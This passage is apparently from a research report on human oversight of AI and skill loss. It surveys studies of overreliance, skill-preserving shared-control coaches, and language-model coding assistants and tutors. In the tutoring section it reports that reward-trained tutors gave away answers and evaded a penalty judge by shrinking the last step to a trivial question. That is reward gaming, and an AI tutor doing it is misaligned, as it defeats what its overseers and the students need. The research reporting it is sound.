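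Some questions have no easy check. Osano's examples include which kind of curve a population's growth follows, and whether a step in an ordinary written proof is valid or only plausible. Answering them takes nearly as much skill as doing the work, and sometimes more, because a plausible error can be harder to catch than to avoid. Osano cites a 2003 study by Selden and Selden in which undergraduates were often poor at judging whether a proof was valid and relied on features such as its format and symbols.

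AI help is also less reliable than the best results suggest. According to Margondai and colleagues, the gains from debate shrink or vanish when the debaters have no information that the judge lacks. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people questions outside their expertise and let them talk to a version of GPT-4 that got 75% of the questions right. Half of the people first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the AI was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, people researched the AI's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

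Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' data. On factual questions, people who talked to the model for longer were less likely to get the answer right. The pattern suggests that many people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't. If so, people and the model succeeded together partly because people could answer questions that the model couldn't. That would support the last link, since people who lost that knowledge would have nothing to add.

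### Which remedies have been tested

Mitchell and colleagues collect six types of remedy for weak oversight, most of them from earlier research on automation. They don't test any of these remedies on people overseeing agents.

| Type | Examples | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Write down a verdict before seeing the AI's; verify before a risky step | Experiments with AI advice, but users may dislike it |
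| Fewer, better decisions | Ask for approval only where judgement matters; review related changes together | User studies of interfaces, with mixed results |
| Monitoring | Plant errors; watch whether reviews get faster | Planted errors measure detection, but the newest proposals are untested |
| Training | Regular work without AI; practice at judging AI output | Good results for practice in medical simulators |
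| Workload | Breaks, shifts and rotation | Earlier research on fatigue |
| Role design | Reviewers who gain nothing from approving; no volume targets | Mainly an argument about incentives |

Friction, such as making people think before they accept an AI's advice, has some of the most direct support. Mitchell and colleagues draw on an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), which found that this kind of friction can reduce overreliance.

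Better displays have helped reviewers less. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checked an agent's work using a new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, so a company that relied on its reviewers' opinions would probably have adopted the interface without noticing that problem.

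The obvious remedy for lost skill is regular practice without AI. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review by McGaghie and colleagues, which found that deliberate practice in simulators taught specific clinical skills better than traditional training. But practising a known procedure may not prepare someone for an unfamiliar AI error.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers may use the data to judge employees. Reviewers who know that the company times them can also leave a page open without reading it, which is harder to get away with if the company plants errors for them to find.

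### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. As Gan and Gan summarise it, Article 14 says providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

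The Act requires overseers to be competent, but it doesn't specify how they are to stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to check that they could cope if an automated component failed. A hospital could appoint an excellent radiologist as overseer and find after five years that she rarely reads a scan unaided, and the Act sets no test that would show whether she is still competent.

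The skills an overseer needs also depend on the kind of oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding kinds. An overseer may take over when the AI fails, detect its errors while it is running, or work with it so well that together they outperform either alone. Taking over requires being able to do the task, while detecting errors requires being able to check the AI's work. The meta-analyses suggest that the third kind is uncommon where the AI is already better than the person.

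Some critics think people can't do what such laws require. Margondai and colleagues cite Green (2022), who surveyed 41 government policies on human oversight of algorithms. Green concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can make a flawed system look safe. Margondai and colleagues propose that regulators instead set measurable standards, such as the share of errors that the person and the AI must catch together.

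A standard that tests the person and the AI together could still hide a loss of human skill, as joint task success does. Gan and Gan propose testing people separately. Their proposal, based on the rules for nuclear reactor operators, combines a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular tests without the checker, and supervised work for anyone who falls short. The minimum would depend on how many errors people must be able to catch rather than on a fixed number of hours.

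## Training shared-control systems to build skill

Minimum practice hours and tests without the AI keep people skilled by taking the AI away for a while. Some engineers are trying a more ambitious approach, building machines that help a person with a task and also make her better at doing it alone. Most of this work is on shared control (often called "shared autonomy" in robotics papers), in which a person and a machine steer the same system at once.

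The standard method blends two commands. If $a_{\text{learner}}$ is what the person does and $a_{\text{expert}}$ is what an expert controller would do, the vehicle carries out

$$a = \alpha\,a_{\text{expert}} + (1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{learner}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the machine's share of control. Suppose a bend needs 30 degrees of steering and a learner turns the wheel by only 10. With $\alpha$ at 0.8, the car steers by 26 degrees and gets round. She turned the wheel by 10 degrees and the car took the bend, so she may well conclude that 10 was about right. On her own, the same movement would take her off the track.

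People credit themselves with a machine's corrections, at least when they don't know about them. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, had 17 students steer a moving dot into a square with two keys. In half of the trials, the computer secretly ignored key presses that would have turned the dot away from the square. When the dot responded slowly, which made the task hard, students felt more in control in the trials where the computer ignored some of their key presses. The experiment measured how much control students felt, not whether they learned, but someone who thinks her wrong key presses worked has little reason to change them.

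Stronger help can also stop a user from practising at all. *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction*, a 2021 paper on robot arms, warns that once a user is confident the robot has recognised the task, she may stop moving the joystick and leave everything to the robot.

### No help, full help and fading help

One simple remedy is to reduce the help as the learner improves. In *Cyber Racing Coach*, Shen, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 48 people in a driving simulator. A motor on the steering wheel let drivers feel how the expert controller would steer. At full strength, the motor also cancelled the force of the drivers' hands, so the controller did all the steering. The computer controlled the speed throughout.

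Everyone drove eight runs alone, then 25 training runs, then eight more alone after a ten-minute break. One group trained without help and another with full help. A third group started with full help, which fell after a run that scored above 90 out of 100 and rose after a worse one. The help also stayed within limits that shrank over the session, and the last training runs had no help.

| Help in training | Score alone, before | Score late in training | Score alone, after |
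|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | about 70 | 68 |
| Full | 39 | about 95 | 63 |
| Fading | 50 | about 85 | 87 |

The group with full help did best at the task with the machine and worst without it. Its members still improved by 24 points, about as much as the people who had practised alone, even though the machine had steered for them in all 25 training runs. They may have learned something from feeling the wheel move, or both groups may have learned a good deal from the test runs. The group with fading help improved by 37 points. It also started slightly ahead, but the difference was not statistically significant.

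This is good evidence that how a machine helps can affect what people learn. But the fading rule sets one level of help for a whole lap, so a driver who handles the straights well but struggles badly in hairpins gets the same help in both.

### Letting people make small mistakes

Other methods determine from moment to moment whether the machine steps in. In *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control*, Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019) had it do so only when the system was in danger of becoming unsafe or unstable. Their results with 20 people suggested that users' own control skill also improved.

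*Fake It Till You Make It* (2020) by Bragg and Brunskill is the starting point for methods designed from the outset to help people learn. Its algorithm compares the long-run value of the learner's action with that of the best action available. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the machine may override the learner, and it is more likely to do so when the difference is larger. The learner can therefore make small mistakes and see what happens, while the machine prevents most of the serious ones.

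To do this, the machine needs nearly correct values for every action in every situation. According to *Proximal State Nudging*, the algorithm also assumes that people learn the way a particular kind of computer program does. A newer approach is meant to avoid both requirements.

### Steering people to where help matters

*Proximal State Nudging*, from May 2026, uses the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of a zone of proximal development, which covers what a learner can do with help but not yet alone. In four steps, the method searches for situations in this zone and steers the learner into them.

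1. For each state $s$, such as a position and speed on the track, it estimates how much help changes the result. This gap is the expected reward with help minus the expected reward without it. The method rescales it to a number $\phi(s)$ between 0 and 1.
2. It considers several paths the vehicle could take over the next few moments and gives each a score, $J = w_1\bar\phi + w_2 R$. Here $\bar\phi$ is the average of $\phi$ along the path, $R$ is the task reward, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are weights.
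3. It steers towards the path with the highest score.
4. It reduces the machine's share of control to $\alpha(1-\phi(s))$, so that help is lowest where the gap is largest.

This example uses three invented situations, with both weights at 0.5 and $\alpha$ at 0.8. To keep the arithmetic simple, $\phi$ equals the gap, and $R$ is the reward with full help.

| Situation | Reward with help | Reward without | Gap | Path score | Machine's share |
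|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.485 | 0.78 |
| Hopeless | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| Middling | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.625 | 0.48 |

An assistant that weighted only task reward would choose the easy path, which has the highest reward. With equal weights on task reward and learning, it would choose the middling path, where the learner's share of control rises from 20% to 52%. Less help will lower the middling path's reward from 0.85, but the assistant would still choose that path as long as the reward stays above 0.57. The weights determine how much success the assistant gives up for practice. In this example, it chooses the middling path whenever learning gets more than about 21% of the total weight.

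Why reduce help exactly where it makes the most difference? The reason goes back to the steering wheel. A learner can connect the result with her own action only if the machine isn't doing most of the work. There is some support for this outside driving. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes research in which students who could ask an AI for help whenever they liked did better in training games and worse later without it. The loss came from requests for help with problems that were difficult but feasible for them. (Students chose when to ask, so the pattern could partly reflect who asked.)

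### A simulated lander and two driving studies

The first test used a computer game in which a spacecraft must land gently on a pad. The learners were also programs, which improved by trial and error over 300 attempts. Those trained with the new method landed without help more often than programs trained with Bragg and Brunskill's rule, with ordinary blending or alone. They also crashed less during training than programs that practised alone.

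In this test, $\alpha$ was only 0.1. The researchers found that giving the machine a larger share didn't improve the joint result and made the learners perform worse on their own.

Sixty people, mostly students, then took part in two studies in a driving simulator. Thirty raced around a track and thirty practised parallel parking. In each study, ten people trained with the new method, ten with ordinary blending at $\alpha = 0.8$, and ten alone.

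Measuring the gap for each person would have taken too long, so the researchers estimated it from other people's performance with and without help. They used 50 drives by novices for racing and 272 attempts by 17 novices for parking. The estimates stayed fixed for the whole session, so the method directed each driver to where help mattered for the average novice, which may not have matched her own needs.

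On the track, the system chose among routes based on five expert drives. In the parking study, it chose among eight starting points for reversing into the space. The task reward was the same for all eight, so the choice depended only on the gap.

| Result | Racing | Parking |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | 2 laps | 4 attempts |
| Improvement when driving alone, compared with blending | About 5 times as large for lap time | More than 7 times as large from an unfamiliar angle |
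| Improvement when driving alone, compared with solo practice | Larger for smoothness and similarity to an expert, smaller for lap time | Larger, mainly from an unfamiliar angle |
| Collisions in practice, compared with solo practice | Less than half | Less than 60% |

The claim of "up to 7x" larger gains comes from the parking study. *Proximal State Nudging* reports these results as ratios and shows the measured values only as bars in charts, which makes the results easy to overrate. The ratio would be seven if people trained with blending cut their parking time by one second and the others cut theirs by seven, but also if the reductions were 0.1 and 0.7 seconds.

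Ordinary blending is also a weak baseline, because at $\alpha = 0.8$ the machine does most of the driving, and nobody designed the blending to teach. Solo practice is a stronger baseline, and against it the racing result is mixed. People who practised alone improved their lap times significantly more. The researchers suggest that these drivers fixated on lap time and neglected smooth control. That may be right, but the researchers had told everyone to finish the lap as quickly as possible.

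The better argument for the method is safety. A learner who crashes twice as often in a simulator loses a few minutes, but nobody could practise that way in a real car or an operating theatre. If people can learn nearly as much with half the collisions, the method is useful even where solo practice teaches slightly more.

*Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from an overlapping team, reports measured values for the same track. It used the gap to decide whether each learner should first practise steering, braking or the throttle. During five minutes of practice, the learner had full control of that one skill and the machine took 80% of the control over the other two. Lap times then fell by an average of 29 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for people who practised alone for the same time. Coaching therefore improved lap times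 more than solo practice in this study, but solo practice did better in the later one. The methods differed and the groups were small, so neither result should carry much weight until somebody repeats it.

### Does a large gap mean that someone can learn?

The gap shows that help matters in a state. It doesn't show that the person can learn to manage without it.

In a fourth situation, added to the invented example, the car begins to slide and only a correction within a twentieth of a second will save it. The reward is 0.90 with the machine's help and 0.20 without, a gap of 0.70. The path score is 0.80, the highest of the four. The method would therefore lead the learner into skids and cut the machine's share of control to 0.24, though no amount of practice would let her react that fast.

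The "hopeless" situation got a low score only because the machine couldn't rescue the learner there either. As the machine improves, fewer such situations remain. If it always succeeds, the gap depends only on how badly the learner does alone, so the method has her practise wherever she is worst. That could be useful, but it may not be the fastest way to learn, just as a beginner at the piano doesn't learn fastest from the hardest piece.

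Srivastava and colleagues checked the gap against expert opinion. A professional racing coach watched videos of 20 learners and ranked the three skills in the order he would teach them. For learners who had driven with strong help, the gap matched the coach's ranking more than 90% of the time. Agreement was significantly worse when the researchers used only how people drove alone. So the gap seems to reflect more than which skills a learner is weak at.

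However, only ten of these learners had strong help, and one coach chose among three broad skills. He put braking first for just two of the 20, which leaves less room for disagreement. His opinion about what someone should practise also does not measure what she would learn.

A direct test would randomly assign people to practise in states with large, medium or small gaps, give every group the same amount of help, and then measure which group's unassisted performance improved most. The driving studies can't separate the effect of the gap from the effect of help because their method is designed to change both which states people practise in and how much help they get.

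### A coach rewarded for the learner's progress

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, reward the machine for the learner's improvement instead of using the gap. The learner and the machine have different rewards, unlike in an assistance game, where they share one. The learner is rewarded for flying a racing drone quickly through a series of gates, with or without help, and the machine is rewarded for her ability to do it alone.

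Ideally, the coach's reward at each moment would be how well she would do from then on if it stopped helping:

$$r^{\text{coach}}_t = \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \mid \text{no more help}\right].$$

Here $r_t$ is her task reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Calculating this throughout training would take a lot of computation because the coach doesn't actually stop helping, so the researchers used the change in her skill, $k_t - k_{t-1}$, instead. These changes add up to her total gain in skill over a session.

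The coach was trained on simulated learners because training it on thousands of real beginners is impractical. Less skilled learners steered more randomly. A learner's skill could rise after a success or a failure, with a different probability for each. Novices gained most from success, while better pilots learned more from failure than novices did.

An invented example shows what the coach learns from this.

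| Learner | Chance of success alone | Chance with help | Chance of improving after success | Chance after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 20% | 80% | 10% | 2% |
| Better pilot | 60% | 95% | 3% | 8% |

Without help, the novice's chance of improving on one attempt is $0.2 \times 10\% + 0.8 \times 2\% = 3.6\%$. With help it is 8.4%, so the coach should help. For the better pilot, the chance is 5.0% without help and about 3.3% with it, so the coach should hold back and let her fail more often.

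That is a sensible way to teach, but it follows from the probabilities assumed in the simulation. There, skill changes depending on whether an attempt succeeds, regardless of how much of the flying the coach did. A real novice may learn very little from a success the machine produced, which was the problem with blended steering.

The coach sets its share of control separately for each steering axis, many times a second. It can't measure a human learner's skill directly, so it estimates it from how fast the learner passes each gate. Every three laps, the learner flies one alone so that the coach's help doesn't affect the estimate. After a crash, the learner tries again from one gate earlier. The researchers also trained the expert controller to fly in a style that people could follow, because a controller trained only to win turned in ways that made no sense to a beginner.

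### What the drone pilots learned

Thirty-three people, most of whom had never flown a drone, trained in a simulator for 15 laps, or about 40 minutes. They controlled only the steering, and the computer handled thrust and pitch. Each had one of three coaches: the new one, a version of the fading rule from Shen and colleagues, or a copilot that corrected the pilot as little as possible. All three gave the same spoken advice and visual cues.

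| Coach | Change in lap time when flying alone | Change in failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for the learner's progress | −27.9% | −3.5 |
| Fading rule | −11.3% | −2.0 |
| Minimal correction | −6.2% | −1.1 |

The improvement in lap time was statistically significant with the new coach (p = 0.005) but not with the other two. Showing that the new coach is better requires comparing the groups with each other. Those comparisons all favoured the new coach, but their p-values were between 0.09 and 0.16, so with 11 people per group the differences could be due to chance.

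Wang and colleagues had no group that practised alone, and forty minutes of unaided flying might have taught people just as much. The racing study shows that this is possible. The result is promising for a first test, and a study three or four times as large, with a solo group, would be well worth running.

The evidence for another recent tutoring system has the same gap. Yuh and Jain (2026), in *A Personalized and Adaptive Intelligent Tutoring System for Psychomotor Learning*, taught 40 people to land a simulated drone. Before most attempts, their system determined whether to help with the controls and whether to give positive, neutral or negative feedback. It was designed to raise skill, keep mental workload suitable, and match learners' confidence to their scores. The last aim is useful for learners who may be crediting themselves with the machine's work.

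All 40 people used the tutor, so the study can't show whether it taught them more than ordinary practice. Learners whose system consistently prioritized workload had the highest final scores. But improvement didn't differ significantly between groups (p = 0.42), so those learners may have been better from the start.

### Experts, and skills that fade over months

These studies with people all looked at learning a movement skill within a single session, and none tested anyone again weeks or months later. Shen and colleagues see promise for long-term benefits, but they tested retention after a ten-minute break.

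Steering is also the kind of skill that airline pilots kept best. They had more trouble with mental skills such as navigation and diagnosis, and nobody has yet shown that a shared-control coach can teach or preserve those.

These studies also don't include experts who are at risk of losing a skill, and *Proximal State Nudging* could work badly for them. Suppose an experienced driver scores 0.95 with help and 0.94 without it everywhere on the track. The gap is 0.01 throughout, so the machine always keeps 79% of the control. She would hardly practise, and the machine would reduce its help only after her skill had faded enough to widen the gap. It could detect that only if she sometimes drove alone and it updated its estimates. It updated them with the simulated lander but not with the human drivers.

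The drone coach has a related weakness, because its simulation lets a learner's skill fall but doesn't make that more likely when the coach has been doing more for her. The proof supporting its training reward covers only the case in which skill never falls. A coach for experts would need a model in which skill fades through disuse, and a trial lasting months. That trial should include a group that uses ordinary assistance but turns it off for an hour each week, because this simple routine might work just as well.

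## Training language models to leave room for people

A shared-control system can change its share of the steering many times a second, but a language model's share of a task depends mostly on how much it writes before it stops. Developers could therefore leave more of the task to people by training the model to stop at the right places.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, tried this with coding assistants. They were addressing a common annoyance, not the loss of skill. An assistant suggests a large block of code, the programmer accepts it, and she then has to fix the part based on a wrong guess about what she wanted.

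### Empowerment

Their objective is empowerment, which they define as the information that a person's actions carry about future states. Suppose someone has four buttons and presses each equally often. If each button opens a different door, anyone who sees the open door knows which button she pressed, so her action carries two bits of information. If all four buttons open the same door, her action carries none. With $a$ as her action, $s$ as the present state and $s^+$ as a future state, her empowerment is

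$$I(a; s^+ \mid s) = H(a \mid s) - H(a \mid s^+, s).$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term is how hard her action is to guess beforehand, and the second is how hard it is to guess once the result is known. The four doors give 2 − 0 = 2 bits, and the single door gives 2 − 2 = 0 bits.

An assistant that maximises a person's empowerment only has to bring her to situations where her choices make a difference, so unlike the assistant in an assistance game, it doesn't need to work out her goal.

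However, this measures her influence while she has the assistant. Someone with a perfect assistant and no skill could still decide exactly what gets built. To protect unassisted performance, developers would have to calculate her influence without the assistant, which Ellis and colleagues don't do.

### Stopping where the next step is uncertain

Empowerment is hard to calculate for long texts, so the Empower method uses an upper bound on it, the first term, $H(a \mid s)$. If a language model can easily predict what the programmer will write next, the text she writes adds little information, and the assistant may as well write it for her.

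Ellis and colleagues take finished programs, cut each one at a random point, and train the assistant to write the next stretch of the original. They choose the longest stretch whose total probability under a language model stays above a threshold.

Suppose the next four tokens (words or pieces of words) have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and the threshold is 0.5. The running product is 0.95, then 0.855, 0.77 and 0.23. The suggestion therefore ends after the third token, and the programmer writes the fourth herself.

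The assistant's uncertainty is an imperfect sign that a choice matters. A variable's name can be hard to predict but make no difference to the program, and a predictable line can involve an important decision. In the clinic's double-booking bug, for example, the lines that check for a free slot and then book it are probably very predictable, so the assistant would write both and the programmer would have no reason to stop there.

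### What happened when people used it

Ellis and colleagues first tested the method on 554 competitive programming problems, with a language model playing the programmer. With a small Llama model as the assistant, the simulated programmer solved 17.6% of the problems after Empower training and at most 7.0% with any other version of the assistant. When a larger model played the programmer, the figures were 28.2% and 17.0%. (The paper's summary gives an average gain of 192% over a conventionally trained assistant, but its detailed results show success roughly doubling.)

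One measure, the discounted pass rate, lowers a correct program's score according to how much the programmer had to read and write, with each token she writes counting five times as much as each token she reads. That makes sense if the aim is to save effort, but it also lowers the score when she gets more practice.

They then ran a study with 18 people, who each worked on a small Python problem for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

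| Result | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| People who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Average length of a suggestion | 44 characters | 82 characters |

Empower made 38% fewer suggestions than the untrained model, and people accepted them at a 31% higher rate. That works out to about 17 accepted suggestions per person, compared with 21 for the untrained model. Empower's suggestions were also about half as long, so it probably wrote less of people's code.

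The threshold in this study was much looser than in the simulations, about 0.06 instead of 0.8. In the example above, a threshold of 0.8 would end the suggestion after two tokens, while 0.06 would let it run past the fourth. Ellis and colleagues chose the looser setting because people in a pilot study tended to prefer it. If developers set the threshold by users' preferences, an assistant will leave users as much work as they feel like doing, which may be less than they need to stay skilled.

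People worked without help only before they had used either assistant, so the study can't show whether Empower preserves skill better than an ordinary assistant does.

The method might even harm beginners. The code a language model predicts most easily includes loops, input handling and other routine parts, which beginners need to practise writing. An experienced programmer loses little when the assistant writes them. The method's threshold is the same for both because it depends on what a language model can predict, not on what the person can write.

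### Training a model to teach

A tutor sometimes has to leave the student a step that the tutor finds obvious. Developers can train a model to do this by having it imitate real tutors. *TeachLM* (2025) describes a model trained on records of real tutoring conversations, with no reward for what students learned. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) reports that LearnLM, the Google model from the British classroom trial, was trained on a mixture of synthetic and human-collected data.

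A language model trained to imitate human tutors can also learn their bad habits. In one collection of tutoring conversations, human tutors gave answers or solved the problem with the student in about 29% of their moves.

Other researchers reward the model based on the student's predicted next response. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025), a model of the student predicts whether each possible reply would lead the student to answer correctly in the next turn, and GPT-4o rates how well the reply teaches. Training then favours replies that do well on both measures.

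Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues measure success later, at the end of the conversation. A language model plays the student, then attempts the problem several times with the whole conversation in its context. The tutor's reward is the share of correct attempts, minus a penalty $\lambda$ if AI judges find that the tutor gave away the solution or taught badly.

In an invented example, a simulated student always succeeds after being given the answer and succeeds 40% of the time after good hints. With a penalty of 0.5 for giving the answer, giving it earns an average reward of 0.5 and hinting earns 0.4, so training favours giving the answer. With a penalty of 0.75, giving the answer earns 0.25, so training favours hinting.

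| Penalty | Rise in the simulated student's success | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 points | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 points | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

With no penalty, the tutor was rewarded only for joint task success, and it did the student's work in nine out of ten conversations. Tutors with a low penalty also got around it, for example by reducing the last step to a question like "2+3=?".

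LearnLM hardly ever gave away solutions in this test, and one version raised the simulated student's success by only 4.3 points. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suspect that it withholds too much help. Yet pupils in the British trial did at least as well with LearnLM as with human tutors. The two studies may have used different versions, and people checked LearnLM's messages in the classroom, but the contrast gives reason to doubt that a simulated student's success on the problem it was tutored on measures good teaching.

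### Testing the student without the tutor

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, come closer to rewarding unassisted performance. Their method has four steps:

1. Before any tutoring, a simulated student attempts a new problem 16 times. The new problem needs the same method as the one the tutor will discuss, but has different numbers or a different story.
2. The tutor and the student talk through the original problem.
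3. The researchers hide everything the tutor wrote, and the student attempts the new problem 16 more times with only its own side of the conversation to look at.
4. The tutor's reward is the student's improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible. A rise from 4 correct attempts to 8 earns $(0.50-0.25)/(1-0.25) = 0.33$, before a deduction for long-winded tutoring.

A small tutor trained on this reward alone still gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, and its student improved about as much as the students of more restrained tutors. Giving the answer no longer raised the reward, because the answer to the old problem doesn't solve the new one. But it didn't lower the reward either, so training didn't remove the behavior.

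Macina and colleagues therefore also required that everything the tutor says be correct and that it not give away the solution, with an AI judge checking both conditions. With these conditions, the small tutor gave away solutions in 31% of conversations. The largest tutor did so in 9%, the same as before training.

The training also changed how the largest tutor taught. Requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9% to 22% of its moves, and explanations fell from 19% to 4%, but the tutor stopped asking the student to work independently. The benefits of independent work appear over several problems, and the reward covered only one. Training on even a good test of unassisted performance can therefore produce a tutor that never asks the student to work alone, if the test comes too soon.

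The simulated student's parameters never change, so it improves only because it can read its own earlier messages, like a pupil taking an exam right after the lesson with her notes open. It can't forget the method by next month, so no reward based on it can detect deskilling.

### More lifelike students

Simulated students can at least make the mistakes that real people make. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built simulators of 60 real learners of chess, English writing and mathematics. They trained the simulators first on many people's records and then on each person's own. The chess simulators predicted a player's move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 when it was told to imitate the same players.

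The chess simulators are less convincing as learners. After reading advice about a bad move, they switched to the right one 91% of the time. The chess records don't show how real players responded to such advice. Instead, the simulators learned from advice written by an AI, and the move a chess engine recommended counted as the correct response. They therefore learned to take good advice almost every time, which few real players do.

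Yang and colleagues then trained a chess tutor by rewarding it when its advice led a simulated player to a better move. Eight competitive players found no misleading factual error in 90.5% of the tutor's replies, compared with 75.7% before this training and 71.6% when GPT-5.4 had acted as the simulated player.

But the reward with the new simulator also included scores for describing the board correctly and for teaching in the intended style, and the GPT-5.4 version had neither. Those scores closely match two of the three qualities the players rated, so the comparison can't show how much the better simulator contributed. The simulated player could still see the advice when it moved, and nobody tested whether real players improved.

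### An exam for real students

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutors built on language models. Ten of them measured what people learned, and only one of those tested whether people could apply it to new material or remember it later.

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is unusual in testing people after months of use. Chung, Zhang and colleagues ran a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei and analysed the results of 770 students. Everyone had the same chatbot, which was told not to give answers until a student had made a real effort. Half of the students worked through practice problems in a fixed order, and an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem for the other half.

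The algorithm estimates a student's starting level, the highest level she can reach and how fast she learns, partly from her edits to her code and the quality of her questions to the chatbot. It simulates many sequences of problems, picks the one with the best predicted performance, gives her its first problem and then updates its estimates.

At the end, everyone took a written exam with no digital devices. Students with the algorithm scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Beginners gained 0.22 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Students with and without the algorithm completed about the same number of problems, so Chung and colleagues think the gain came from more time and effort on each one.

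Among these studies, this trial is the best evidence that a system can plan for what people will be able to do later and raise their unassisted performance. But the researchers used the exam to judge the trial, not as the reward for training the algorithm. They also didn't train the chatbot, and since both groups had it, the trial can't show whether the chatbot itself helped or harmed learning.

### Giving people tasks at the edge of their ability

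*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, February 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, suggests that systems that divide work between people and AI should take people's skills into account. They would occasionally give people tasks that AI would otherwise do, purely to keep them in practice. For junior staff, they would track each person's progress and assign tasks just beyond what she can do alone, in the same zone of proximal development that *Proximal State Nudging* uses for driving. The AI could provide a template at first and withdraw it as she improves.

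Suppose a junior programmer at the clinic software company has a 98% chance of correctly changing a button's label, a 60% chance of correctly writing an appointment-reminder function, and a 5% chance of correctly redesigning the booking database. The AI does better at all three. A system that assigns work only to maximize this week's output would give her none of these tasks, but under the proposal she would write the reminder function.

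Tomašev and colleagues don't test the idea or say how much output a company should give up for it. The Taipei algorithm does something similar with practice problems, where a failed attempt harms nobody. Someone has to check a task that a junior gets wrong 40% of the time, and the economic models of delegation suggest that a company will accept this extra work only if it expects to need the junior's skill later.

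### Why skill is hard to reward

A developer could in principle add skill to the training objective directly:

$$J + w\,(k_{\text{after}} - k_{\text{before}}).$$

Here $J$ is joint task success, $k$ is the person's unassisted performance, and $w$ is the weight on their improvement. Wang and colleagues rewarded their drone coach similarly, but with simulated pilots. For a language model, the difficulty is measuring $k$ often and accurately enough to train on it.

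Testing real people is expensive, and the results come late. One pass through the 8,671 pairs of problems that Macina and colleagues prepared would take well over 100,000 answers after tutoring, and no person can attempt the same problem 16 times without being influenced by earlier attempts. A single test is also noisy. If someone knows half the material, her score on a 20-question test has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, far more than one conversation is likely to change it. If she does well a month later, the result doesn't show which of the assistant's several hundred replies helped. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues agree that a delayed test on new problems is the true measure of learning, but they leave it to future work.

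Most of these projects use simulated learners because they answer at once and cost little. But Adak and colleagues report that teachers find simulated students unrealistically attentive, and that comparisons show simulated and real learners make different errors and learn differently. A tutor trained with simulated learners can therefore learn methods that work only on them.

An assistant that influences the test could also raise the score without teaching anything. Suppose the clinic software company measures a programmer's skill by her success on the tasks the assistant leaves to her. She gets 95% of easy tasks right and 40% of hard ones. If half of her tasks are easy, she scores 67.5%. If the assistant leaves her nine easy tasks for every hard one, she scores 89.5%, and training would reward the assistant even though her skill hasn't changed. A system that routes tasks by skill is especially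 vulnerable to this problem because it chooses the tasks it uses to estimate a person's skill.

Macina and colleagues prevent this by fixing the test problem and measuring the baseline before the tutor says anything, so the tutor can't pick an easier test or make the student look worse at the start. In Taipei, the algorithm had no influence over the exam. A company could do the same by having someone else draw test tasks at random from a fixed range of difficulty for people to do without the AI.

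## When an assistant should hold back help

Even a developer who could measure skill perfectly would have to choose $w$, the weight that training gives to a person's improvement. A high weight makes the assistant leave more of the work to the person. If the weight is zero, the assistant does whatever finishes the task best, and there are good arguments for choosing zero for many people.

### The case for full help

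Some skills stop mattering. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but now has GPS. In their view, losing this skill does not make her less able to live by her own values.

Calculators are the best-studied precedent. The two reviews of classroom studies that Margondai and colleagues cite, by Hembree and Dessart (1986) and Ellington (2003), found gains in both basic operations and problem solving. A gain on a test that allows calculators is only joint task success, so the more important result here is that neither review found a general loss of skill. (An average over dozens of studies could still hide harm to some age groups.)

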